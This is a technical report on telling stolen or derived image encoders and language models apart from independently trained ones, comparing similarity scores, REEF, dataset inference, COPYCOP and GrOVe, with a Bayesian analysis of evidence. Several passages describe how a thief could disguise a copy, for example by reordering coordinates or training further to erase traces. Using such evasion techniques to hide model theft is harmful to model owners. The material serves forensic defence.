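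Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA that counts only very short distances. After calibration, most pairs of models showed no agreement beyond chance. If the same holds for separately trained image encoders, they would often give an image the same nearest neighbour but at different distances. S would then distinguish a copy from an honest encoder mainly by those distances.

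## How alike independently trained encoders are

Separately trained encoders have a cosine score near zero because their coordinates are unrelated, but they may still be alike in other ways. If they differed only by a rotation, any score that ignores rotation would be the same for an independently trained encoder as for a perfect copy. Theory gives conditions under which encoders would differ only by a rotation. In experiments, some encoders have come close to this and others have been far from it.

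### Why training can fix everything except the orientation

Consider a model that turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and a text $y$ into a vector $g(y)$, and learns to pick the right text for each image. It gives text $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, with the temperature absorbed into the vectors. Suppose a second model, with vectors $\tilde f(x)$ and $\tilde g(y)$, learns the same probabilities. The ratio of the probabilities of $y$ and a reference text $y_0$ is then the same in both models, so

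$$f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)=\tilde f(x)\cdot\bigl(\tilde g(y)-\tilde g(y_0)\bigr).$$

Take $d$ different texts, where $d$ is the width, and stack the differences as the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $\tilde L$ for the second. The equations combine into $L^\top f(x)=\tilde L^\top\tilde f(x)$. If the texts are varied enough for $\tilde L$ to be invertible, then

$$\tilde f(x)=A\,f(x),\qquad A=(\tilde L^\top)^{-1}L^\top .$$

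The matrix $A$ does not depend on the image, so the same linear map connects the two encoders for every image. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published this argument in 2021. It requires that the two models give equal probabilities, that the vectors affect those probabilities only through dot products, and that the texts are sufficiently varied.

A linear map can still stretch some directions more than others. To rule this out, Gupta and colleagues use the fact that many image-and-text models scale every vector to length 1. Since $f(x)$ and $Af(x)$ both have length 1,

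$$f(x)^\top\bigl(A^\top A-I\bigr)f(x)=0\quad\text{for every image }x.$$

The matrix in brackets is symmetric and has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, and each image gives one equation. With enough varied images, the only solution is $A^\top A=I$, so $A$ is orthogonal. If the models also agree on the similarity of every image and text, the same map connects the text vectors, because $f(x)\cdot g(y)=Af(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)$ implies $g(y)=A^\top\tilde g(y)$ and therefore $\tilde g(y)=A\,g(y)$.

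At a width of 512, the theorem applies only with at least 131,328 images. None of the five datasets in Gupta and colleagues' experiments is that large, so the theorem does not guarantee a rotation on them. It still explains why a rotation is plausible if the two models agree on images in general.

Two models that reach the lowest possible contrastive loss on the same data should agree, because the best similarity score depends only on how often each image and text occur together. For models trained on different data, Gupta and colleagues assume that each dataset is a filtered sample of the same underlying distribution, and that the chance of keeping a text does not depend on its image. A safety filter on captions would break the second assumption, because it removes the captions of some kinds of photograph more often than others.

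Approximate agreement gives a much weaker guarantee. If similarities differ by up to $\varepsilon$, Gupta and colleagues bound the error of the best linear map by $\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the second model's text vectors. Those vectors have length 1, so $\sigma$ cannot exceed 1, and at a width of $d=512$ the bound is at least $22.6\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ the bound is at least 1.13, which is more than the length of the vectors, so it is too loose to be useful.

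### Encoders that learn from images alone

The victims in the 2022 experiments learned without captions. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that contrastive training can let such encoders recover the hidden factors that generate the images, up to an orthogonal map. They assumed that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, and that one image's factors in a training pair follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around the other's. Two encoders that both recover the factors therefore differ only by an orthogonal map.

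*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) replaces the assumptions about hidden factors with assumptions about the training pairs. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to return similar vectors for two related inputs, called a positive pair, while an extra loss term stops it from returning the same vector for every input. In the version the paper analyses, the loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, and the vectors' coordinates must be uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

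The solution depends on which inputs the positive pairs connect. Let $\pi(z,z')$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of $z$ and $z'$, let $p(z)$ be the probability of $z$, and form the matrix

$$K_{zz'}=\frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}} .$$

The lowest-loss encoder takes its $k$ coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of $K$, excluding the constant one. If the $k$-th of their eigenvalues is strictly larger than the next, the solution is unique up to an orthogonal map. If the two are equal, the loss is the same whichever of the corresponding directions the encoder keeps, so two encoders may keep different information.

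Two laboratories that exactly minimised this loss on the same positive pairs would therefore produce the same vectors in different orientations. Their encoders would have a Procrustes similarity and CKA of 1 and a cosine score close to zero, the same scores as a perfect copy that a thief has rotated.

When the positive pairs differ, the result weakens gradually. With $K_1$ and $K_2$ for the two encoders and $\delta$ for the gap between the $k$-th eigenvalue and the next in $K_2$, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the root-mean-square distance between the encoders after the best rotation is at most

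$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_F .$$

They checked a slightly tighter version of this bound on 300 randomly generated examples with 8 to 39 inputs each, and the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

Real encoders depart from this theory because SimCLR uses a different loss and training does not reach the exact minimum. The small network that SimCLR adds during training can also undo any invertible linear map, so even if its output were perfectly determined, the encoder's own vector could still differ by more than a rotation.

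### A rotation between image-and-text models

Gupta and colleagues tested three pairs of separately trained models. They compared OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with a CLIP model of the same architecture trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They also compared OpenAI's larger CLIP ViT-L/14 with two other image-and-text models, SigLIP and FLAVA. The main results come from Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They used 2,944 images to fit the map and 3,669 for testing.

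For each pair, they scaled the vectors to length 1, subtracted each model's mean over the fitting images, and computed the best orthogonal map from the cross-covariance matrix, as for Procrustes similarity. To map a new image's vector, they subtracted the first model's mean, rotated the result and added the second model's mean. This raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near zero to about 0.8–0.9.

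Adding the second model's mean back makes these cosines higher than a centred score would be. Suppose the mean accounts for a share $q$ of the average squared length, and the centred vectors have an average cosine of $c$ after rotation. The reported cosine is then about $q+(1-q)c$. A reported 0.85 would correspond to a centred cosine of 0.70 if $q$ were 0.5, and of 0.50 if $q$ were 0.7. All the photographs show cats or dogs, so $q$ may well be large. The figures of 0.8 to 0.9 are therefore not directly comparable with C or with Procrustes similarity on centred vectors.

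Other results do not depend on the size of the cosine. After rotation, the first model's image vectors worked in the second model's coordinates. Gupta and colleagues fitted the map on some breeds and tested it on the rest, and accuracy levelled off once they had fitted it on about 10 to 15 breeds, or roughly 800 to 1,200 photographs. A map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, which has 100 kinds of object, once they recalculated the means on the new images.

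The map carried over to text, as the theory predicts. Gupta and colleagues fitted it on images alone and applied it to the vectors of short descriptions such as "a photo of a" followed by the breed. This made the two models' vectors for the same description much more similar, and the first model's rotated vector usually matched the second model's vector for the same breed. Fitting the map on text and applying it to images worked less well, probably because the descriptions provide far fewer and less varied examples.

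An unrestricted linear map and a small neural network both gave higher cosines on images than the rotation did, but lower accuracy at matching images with text. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which map gave the highest cosine between texts. Even so, the maps that can stretch the vectors fitted the images better but distorted their relation to text, which suggests that the true relation between the encoders is close to a rotation.

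The comparison closest to a theft dispute, reported in an appendix, is between CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ in architecture but were probably trained by OpenAI on the same data. The map carried over to text better for this pair than for the pairs trained on different data. An honest competitor who uses the victim's public dataset may therefore produce an encoder that resembles the victim more closely than the encoders in any of the three main pairs resemble each other.

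### Satellite encoders that a rotation barely matches

Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *DuoJEPA*. They trained one encoder on optical satellite images and another on radar images of the same places. Their method normally trains the encoders together, with an extra layer in each that learns to translate its vectors into the other's coordinates. As a control, they trained both without the translation objective, so neither influenced the other.

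Gokmen and colleagues fitted a rotation, with one overall scale factor, on 8,000 pairs of images. They then mapped each test image's vector into the other encoder's coordinates and checked whether the image of the same place was among the ten nearest of 4,000 candidates. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for finding the radar image from the optical one and the second is for the reverse.

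| Map between the encoders | Trained separately (%) | Trained together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Rotation | 7.1 and 11.4 | 70.4 and 69.5 |
| Rotation after standardising each coordinate | 17.6 and 20.6 | 73.7 and 75.6 |
| Linear map | 31.7 and 27.8 | Not reported |
| Linear map after standardising | 40.0 and 30.5 | Not reported |

The separately trained encoders have something in common, since a rotation finds the right image 28 to 46 times as often as chance. But a linear map finds it about 2.5 to 4.5 times as often as a rotation does, so most of what they share is lost when the map can only rotate. This fits the training method, which, like SimCLR, applies its loss to the output of an extra network and so does not fix the encoder's own vectors up to a rotation.

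Gokmen and colleagues trained the control only once, and with ten times the weight on the term that prevents collapse, so the translation objective was not the only change. The difference between 7% and 70% is still large enough that the translation objective probably caused most of it.

### Data, objective and size

Gupta and colleagues report average cosines and whether a vector is near the right breed, whereas Gokmen and colleagues require a match to the exact image among 4,000. Two encoders that agree on categories but not on finer distinctions could pass the first test and fail the second.

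The inputs also differ, since Gupta and colleagues gave both models the same photograph. An optical image records reflected sunlight, while radar responds to the roughness, shape and moisture of the surface, and the two images of a place could be taken up to 29 days apart. The difference in inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the jointly trained encoders found the right image 70% of the time from the same kinds of input. The images therefore share enough information for much better matching when training rewards the encoders for finding it.

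The training objective is a better explanation. The image-and-text models all learned to match photographs with captions, so captions gave them a common target. The satellite encoders learned only to give similar vectors to two crops of one image. Balestriero and LeCun's theory predicts that a rotation will align encoders of different kinds of input when each encoder's positive pairs are two separate observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. Two crops of one photograph also share its viewpoint and lighting, so an encoder may use some coordinates to represent these. No rotation can match those coordinates to an encoder whose inputs lack that information.

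Balestriero and LeCun tested this by training text encoders on the same captions with different objectives and comparing each with a separately trained image encoder. They measured how much the ten nearest neighbours overlapped, which by chance would again be about 0.01. The overlap was 0.062 when the positive pairs were two captions of one photograph, 0.047 when they were two parts of one caption, and 0.042 when the encoder learned to predict the next word.

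More training data also raised the overlap, but some objectives needed more data than others. On a different set of images, a text encoder trained on pairs of descriptions reached an overlap of 0.109 with the image encoder DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-word prediction needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. The amount of training may also explain some of the gap between the two studies, since the OpenAI and LAION CLIP models each trained on about 400 million captioned images, while the separately trained satellite encoders trained on about one million pairs of images for 20,000 steps.

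Model size explains less of the similarity between encoders. The satellite encoders and the smaller CLIP models all use the ViT-B architecture. In Balestriero and LeCun's comparison, a text encoder with 109 million parameters overlapped more with DINOv2 (0.184) than Qwen2.5-72B did (0.154), although Qwen2.5-72B is a language model about 660 times the encoder's size.

In a theft dispute, both encoders usually process the same kind of input. Two encoders that learned from crops of photographs can both keep information about viewpoint and lighting, and a rotation could match this too. Balestriero and LeCun report that DINOv2, which learned from crops, had an overlap of 0.144 with a separately trained encoder that also learned from crops, and 0.132 with one that learned from different frames of a video. The satellite result therefore probably understates how alike two independently trained image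 encoders would be, though neither study rotated one image-only encoder onto another trained on the same photographs.

### Separately trained language models

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, examined whether similar internal vectors are evidence that one language model derives from another. They first compared two unrelated sets of random vectors. With $N = 200$ inputs and a width of $d = 8{,}192$, CKA was 0.976, as the approximation $d/(N+d)$ predicts, while debiased CKA was 0.001.

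They then compared seven models from different releases, none derived from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The inputs were 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across pairs and averaged 0.69. The two Qwen2.5 models, which come from one developer, scored highest, but Llama and Mistral, which come from different developers, scored 0.774.

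To see how much of the similarity came from the architecture, Tang and colleagues gave the same seven networks random weights. Debiased CKA then averaged 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Even untrained networks give related prompts somewhat related vectors, so their representations are partly similar. Training raised the average by 0.23.

This agreement is stronger than theory would suggest. Balestriero and LeCun use essentially the same argument as for images and texts to show that next-word prediction determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. CKA can change a lot under such a map, so the theorem does not require two well-trained language models to have a high CKA.

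### REEF as a test case

The results matter for REEF, an earlier method for tracing where a language model came from. REEF runs 200 prompts through both models, takes the last token's vector at layer 18 for each prompt, and compares the two sets of vectors with ordinary CKA. It treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated. REEF needs access to the suspect model's internals, but CKA lets it compare models of different widths.

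REEF relies on the idea that further training can change a model's weights considerably while leaving most of the arrangement of its vectors intact. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the competing method ATTNDIFF, found strong support for this when they applied REEF to six models that other developers had made by training Llama-2-7B further.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | Similarity of weights | REEF score |
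|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.997 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.995 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.996 |

REEF still identified a derived model after 700 billion tokens of further training, when the score from directly comparing weights had dropped to about half. REEF's score for the derived model was also well above those of the separately trained models that Tang and colleagues tested.

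Lower scores are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also tested FuseLLM-7B, whose makers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the outputs of two other models as well. REEF scored FuseLLM-7B at 0.9996 against Llama-2-7B but only 0.67 and 0.62 against the other two. Both of these lower scores exceed 0.5 and so would count as correct detections, but Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.72 for unrelated pairs.

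They calculated that average from the base and instruction-tuned versions of their seven models. They counted the two versions of the same model as related and all other pairs as unrelated.

| REEF comparison at layer 18 | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5 on ordinary CKA. Debiasing lowered the average for both related and unrelated pairs, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against the unrelated base version of Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the 0.674 it scored against its own instruction-tuned version.

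In a larger test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, REEF classified every pair as related at the threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would do better, because the related pairs averaged 0.889 and the unrelated pairs 0.728, but the Qwen3 example shows that it would still misclassify some pairs.

The same test contradicts an earlier result for ATTNDIFF. Zhang and colleagues measured scores below 0.22 for unrelated model families, whereas Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.751 when they applied the method to their own models and prompts. Related pairs averaged 0.988, so a threshold well above 0.5 might still separate the groups. But one team's scores for unrelated models evidently may not hold for another team's models and prompts. Tang and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which gives them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of the others.

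### Three meanings of "unrelated"

Two encoders can be unrelated in three senses, and a score can use any of them as its zero. The inputs may be paired at random, so that each of the victim's vectors is compared with the suspect's vector for a different input. The suspect may be an untrained network given the same inputs as the victim. Or the suspect may be a competent network that was trained separately. Tang and colleagues measured debiased CKA in situations close to all three.

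| Comparison | Average debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Random vectors, as if the inputs were paired at random | 0.001 |
| Networks with random weights, given the same prompts | 0.46 |
| Competent models trained separately | 0.69 |

The scores in earlier sections differ in which of these they use.

| Score | What its zero means |
|---|---|
| Exact mutual information | Each encoder receives its own independently drawn input |
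| Debiased CKA, and scores calibrated by shuffling | Inputs paired at random |
| Mutual information score, S | An untrained network |
| Cosine score, C | No shared orientation, which is true in all three cases |
| Ordinary CKA and Procrustes similarity | None of the three, since even random pairing gives a positive value |

C appears to be the exception, because competent, separately trained encoders do score near zero on it. But so do untrained networks, encoders with shuffled inputs, and rotated copies.

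Only the comparison with competent, separately trained encoders is relevant to theft. The accused company sells a working product, so nobody needs to show that its encoder has learned something or that it responds to the same photograph as the victim does. Every pair among Tang and colleagues' seven models would almost certainly pass a shuffling test. On S's scale, where untrained networks score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, their average pair of separately trained models would score 0.43.

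In the 2022 results, the best independent encoder compared with the SVHN victim had an S of 0.90, and the copy made with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries had 0.94. If S were rescaled so that this competent independent encoder scored 0 and a perfect match still scored 1, the copy would score 0.40. The rescaling would also multiply errors by ten, so the variation of 0.03 in Dziedzic and colleagues' measurements would become 0.3.

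This zero also depends on the victim and the images, since S for independent encoders varied widely with both. An owner would have to measure it on independently trained encoders that resemble the suspect in training data, objective and architecture.

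## From a similarity score to a finding of theft

An owner who has scored a suspect still has to decide how far the score should change anyone's mind. That depends on how often a copy would get such a score and how often an independent encoder would. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds of theft by it:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{independent}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{copied})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{independent})}.$$

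A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

### The cosine score and S as evidence

The following calculations are original to this report. They assume that other facts, such as that the suspect's maker used the owner's interface heavily, already put the probability of theft at 5%.

Suppose first that C is at least 0.5 at a width of 512. Six of the 11 copies of the SVHN victim scored that high, so take the probability that a copy does so as one half. If an independent encoder's orientation is random, its C has a standard deviation of about 0.014 even when its vectors spread over only ten effective directions. A score of 0.5 is then more than 35 standard deviations from zero and will not happen by chance. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often an innocent suspect's coordinates match the victim's for a lawful reason, usually a shared starting checkpoint. If one innocent suspect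 in 1,000 scores this high for such a reason, the ratio is 500. If one in ten does, it is only 5. An owner can defend the ratio of 500 if they trained the victim from random weights and never released a checkpoint, but not if they fine-tuned a popular public encoder.

A C near zero is much weaker evidence of innocence. Let $h$ be the share of thieves whose copies lose the victim's orientation, because the thief reordered the output coordinates or trained the copy only on distances. These copies have about the same distribution of C as independent encoders, so a score near zero is about $h$ times as likely from a thief as from an innocent developer (a likelihood ratio of about $h$). Reordering coordinates takes a few lines of code, so $h$ is close to 1 for thieves who know about the test, and a low score is then almost no evidence either way.

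All three copies made with the most queries had an S of at least 0.90 against the SVHN victim, but so did two of the three independent encoders, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If weaker copies are included, only five of the 11 copies reached 0.90. The ratio then falls to 0.68, so a high S would count slightly against theft.

| Finding | Probability if copied | Probability if independent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft, from 5% |
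|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at least 0.5, lawful match rare | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 96% |
| C at least 0.5, lawful match common | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 21% |
| C near zero, half of thieves disguise copies | 0.5 | about 1 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| S at least 0.90, well-made copies only | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 7% |

The last two rows both apply to the SVHN copy whose coordinates Dziedzic and colleagues reordered, which had a C near zero and an S of 0.94. Reordering doesn't affect S, so the ratios multiply to 0.75. Together, the two scores would make theft seem slightly less likely than before, even though the copy was stolen.

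The weakest assumption is that real thieves make copies like those in the experiment. Sending more queries would raise both scores, and training a smaller network might lower them.

### What a few comparison encoders can establish

Raising the threshold for S to 0.92 seems to help, because five of the 11 copies reach it and none of the three independent encoders does. But three encoders say little about how often innocent ones would reach it. If a share $p$ of independent encoders score above a threshold, the probability that $k$ randomly chosen ones all fall below it is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest false-accusation rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

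$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Independent encoders tested, none above the threshold | False-accusation rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With three encoders, even a threshold that every copy passes guarantees a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.63, or 1.6. The same limit applies to C if the only evidence is a count of encoders. The case for C is stronger because random orientation explains why encoders that are not copies should score near zero.

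An owner can also rank the suspect's score against the scores of $k$ comparison encoders. If the suspect is innocent and no different in kind from the others, it will rank first by chance with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is a quarter when $k = 3$.

Both calculations require comparison encoders that resemble the innocent encoders an owner might accuse. The most important ones share the victim's training data, architecture and training objective but start from different random weights. Waheed and colleagues call an independent encoder trained on the victim's own data the worst case for false accusations. If the suspect's maker might have started from a public checkpoint, the set must also include encoders fine-tuned from that checkpoint. A hundred encoders trained on unrelated images would satisfy the formula but would not show how closely an innocent competitor's encoder would match the victim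 if both were trained on the same images.

Training a hundred small encoders would cost about $5,900, based on the $58.68 that Sha and colleagues reported for one CIFAR10 encoder. Training a hundred large commercial encoders may be impossible. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle in lawsuits over training data. To measure the false-positive rate, someone would have to find out how often the test flags a model trained without the disputed data, and nobody outside the company can retrain a production model to do that.

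Testing the suspect on more inputs does not replace testing more independent encoders. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test in which a developer is accused if the model's loss on one disputed item is below 0.5. Suppose that half of all models trained without the item have a loss of 0 on it, while their loss on every other unseen item is 1. Running the test on thousands of other items would produce no false accusations, but the real error rate on the disputed item is 50%. Similarly, passing 20,000 images through one independent encoder shows how that encoder behaves, not how often independent encoders resemble the victim.

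### Looking for traces of the training data

Some tests check for signs of derivation instead of overall resemblance. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed one alongside their two scores, adapting a method for classifiers called dataset inference. An encoder tends to treat its training images slightly differently from new ones, and the test relies on a copy inheriting some of that difference. The test has four steps.

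1. Split the victim's private training images into two parts, and gather unseen images from the same distribution.
2. Pass the first part through the suspect, scale the vectors to length 1 and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This describes the distribution of the vectors as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters.
3. Calculate the average log-likelihood under this mixture for the second part of the training images, $u_P$, and for the unseen images, $u_N$.
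4. Use a t-test to check whether $u_P$ is higher than $u_N$ by more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 counts as theft, and anything else is inconclusive.

The mixture had ten clusters for the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims and 50 for the ImageNet victim. Each suspect gets its own mixture, so the test doesn't compare the suspect's coordinates with the victim's and works for encoders of any width. The table gives the range of p-values for the copies made with the most queries and for the other encoders.

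| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | $6\times10^{-82}$ | $3\times10^{-125}$ | $6\times10^{-14}$ |
| Copies | $9\times10^{-7}$ to 0.04 | $6\times10^{-41}$ to 0.01 | $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Disguised copies | $7\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | $7\times10^{-4}$ to 0.006 | $7\times10^{-4}$ to 0.008 |
| Independent encoders | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.54 |

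The test gave the right answer for all of these encoders, including copies with reordered coordinates or added zeros. The exact p-values are less reliable. The main results give $2\times10^{-4}$ for the SVHN victim's copy made with 50,000 CIFAR10 queries, but an appendix gives $10^{-17}$.

The test often missed copies made with fewer queries. Of the 60 copies that Dziedzic and colleagues list by number of queries, 36 had a p-value above 0.05. When the thief sent SVHN images to the CIFAR10 victim, the test missed every copy made with 30,000 queries or fewer. Results for the ImageNet victim were erratic. With CIFAR10 queries, the test caught a copy made with 10,000 but missed those made with 30,000 and 40,000. All these missed copies had a C of at least 0.07, far above any independent encoder's, so C would have caught them if the thief had not disguised the output.

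Further training also removes the traces. The researchers continued training a copy of the SVHN victim on 50,000 CIFAR10 images with an ordinary contrastive loss.

| Further passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | $5\times10^{-12}$ |
| 10 | $9\times10^{-6}$ |
| 25 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.85 |

Twenty-five passes are a quarter of what the researchers used to train a copy in the first place, so a thief could afford them.

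The test could also implicate an innocent developer, because it detects an encoder's connection to the training data, and a developer who lawfully trained on the same data has that connection too. The victim in the first row of the earlier table was trained directly on CIFAR10, so an honest competitor who did the same could get a p-value as extreme as the victim's and appear more guilty than any developer who stole the encoder. The test therefore makes sense only when the training data are private.

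The original version of dataset inference, designed for classifiers, can lead to false accusations even when the suspect and victim share no training data. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for models trained on separate samples from the same distribution. In its simplified linear setting, with ten noise dimensions and 50,000 training examples, the false-accusation rate is 31% if the owner reveals 10,000 private examples and 49% if the owner reveals ten. Its experiments also produced confident false accusations. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), citing other work, reports a high false-positive rate for the encoder version when the suspect was trained on similar data.

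A random split of the data offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues prove that a test on a single model can have a known error rate if the owner chose the target data at random from a set of alternatives and the suspect's training did not depend on that choice. Dziedzic and colleagues propose a protocol that could meet these conditions. An arbitrator pools the images and randomly decides which ones the victim will train on, so an encoder with no connection to that decision should not systematically favour either group. But the arbitrator has to make the split before the victim is trained, so an owner who did not randomly withhold images beforehand cannot fix this later.

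### Inputs that leave the output unchanged

COPYCOP, the test by Nandakumar and Chakrabarti for graph encoders, relies on inputs where the victim's output is flat, barely changing after a small nudge in a certain direction. The chain rule explains why a copy's output should be flat there too. Let $h(x)$ be the victim's vector for input $x$, and suppose the thief returns $\phi(h(x))$ for some smooth function $\phi$. If $\nabla_w$ is the rate of change when the input moves in direction $w$, and $J_\phi$ is the matrix of $\phi$'s derivatives, then

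$$\nabla_w\,\phi(h(x))=J_\phi\,\nabla_w h(x).$$

When $\nabla_w h(x)$ is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, whatever $\phi$ is. The converse holds if $\phi$ is locally invertible, because $J_\phi$ then maps only the zero vector to zero. The derivative $\nabla_w$ of the victim is therefore zero at exactly the same inputs as that of a perfect but disguised copy.

For example, suppose a victim returns $(x_1^2,\,x_2)$ for an input with two features. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 moves the output by 0.0001 when $x_1=0$ and by 0.0201 when $x_1=1$. A copy that swaps the coordinates and triples one of them returns $(x_2,\,3x_1^2)$, and the same changes in $x_1$ move its output by 0.0003 and 0.0603. The ratio of the first movement to the second is 0.005 for both encoders. An unrelated encoder that returns $(x_1+x_2,\,x_1-x_2)$ moves by 0.014 at both values of $x_1$, a ratio of 1.

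A real copy is only approximate, so the test uses a small nudge of size $\delta$ and averages over many inputs:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{average of } q \text{ at the victim's flat inputs}}{\text{average of } q \text{ at random inputs}},\qquad q=\frac{\lVert f(x+\delta w)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where $f$ is the suspect. Suppose the copy's vectors are within $\varepsilon$ of the victim's before the disguise, and the disguise multiplies distances by factors between $a$ and $b$. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti prove that $\beta$ is then at most of order $(b/a)^2\max(\varepsilon/\delta,\delta)$. A thief can weaken this guarantee by stretching some distances much more than others. For an independent encoder, $\beta$ is at least about $\gamma$, the share of the victim's flat inputs that are not flat for that encoder. This part requires the remaining inputs to be unremarkable for the independent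 encoder, so that it reacts to them as it does to random ones.

The researchers replaced the ratio with a percentile in their experiments. It should average about 50 for an independent encoder, and most independent encoders did score near that. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen copy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent encoder, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was a perfect 1 in 73% of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the lowest was 0.64. The averages for the five architectures ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. AUC measures only the ranking, so an owner still has to choose a threshold, which again requires many independent encoders.

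In GrOVe, the earlier direct comparison of graph encoders, Waheed and colleagues first measured the plain distance between the two vectors for each input, but the distances for copies and independent encoders overlapped too much. They then trained a small classifier on the squared difference in each coordinate. It labelled about 90% of vector pairs as similar when the suspect was a copy and about 10% when it was independent. They counted a suspect as a copy if the classifier labelled more than half its pairs as similar. The false-accusation rate was 3.4% on one dataset, 2.2% on another and at most 0.2% on the other four, with no missed copies. C may have the same problem as the plain distances, since an average distance failed even for undisguised copies.

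GrOVe deals with disguises by having the verifier check the suspect's network for layers that transform the output. This may not be enough, because a thief can reorder the output by rearranging the existing weights, without adding a layer. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested both methods on 20 disguises and counted how often a disguise changed which of two encoders looked more like a copy.

| Disguise | COPYCOP, range over architectures (%) | GrOVe, range over architectures (%) |
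|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0 | 0–15 |
| Rotation | 0 | 0–16 |
| Rotation and scaling by 5 | 0 | 0–48 |
| Exponential of every coordinate | 9–40 | 0–27 |
| Adding 1 to every coordinate | 2–21 | 0 |

Across all 20 disguises, COPYCOP averaged 1% to 10%, depending on the architecture, and GrOVe averaged 15% to 26%. But three of the disguises change the width of the vectors, which GrOVe cannot handle, and its averages include these as complete failures. On the other 17, both methods average 7%. COPYCOP's advantages are that it accepts any width and is unaffected by rotation.

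Neither method has been proved on encoders like the 2022 victims. In 11 of COPYCOP's 14 datasets, the vectors had only eight coordinates. A flat input must leave every coordinate unchanged, so such inputs should be harder to find for an encoder that returns 512 or more coordinates. COPYCOP reports that the search took longer as the width grew.

### Following a vector through the layers

Tang and colleagues, who found high similarity between unrelated language models, proposed comparing how each model builds its vectors. A language model turns a prompt into an initial vector $h^{(0)}$, and each layer adds something to it. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the vector after $l$ layers, for the last token of the prompt. The test records three numbers at each layer:

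$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert},\qquad \rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad \lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert.$$

For each prompt and layer, the test measures how much the layer changes the vector, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the vector has moved from its start. These three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering or rotating the model's coordinates doesn't change them. The test subtracts each layer's average over 200 prompts, puts the three numbers on a common scale, and takes the cosine between the two models' triples for each prompt and layer. The score is the average of these cosines. If the models have different numbers of layers, the test matches layers by relative depth.

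On the 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs used to test REEF, the score averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. The score stayed above 0.999 for the six further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B that REEF had also identified. It was at least 0.88 for versions of that model with large parts removed, at least 0.82 for other models with weights stored at lower precision, and at least 0.80 for a model that combined the weights of three others.

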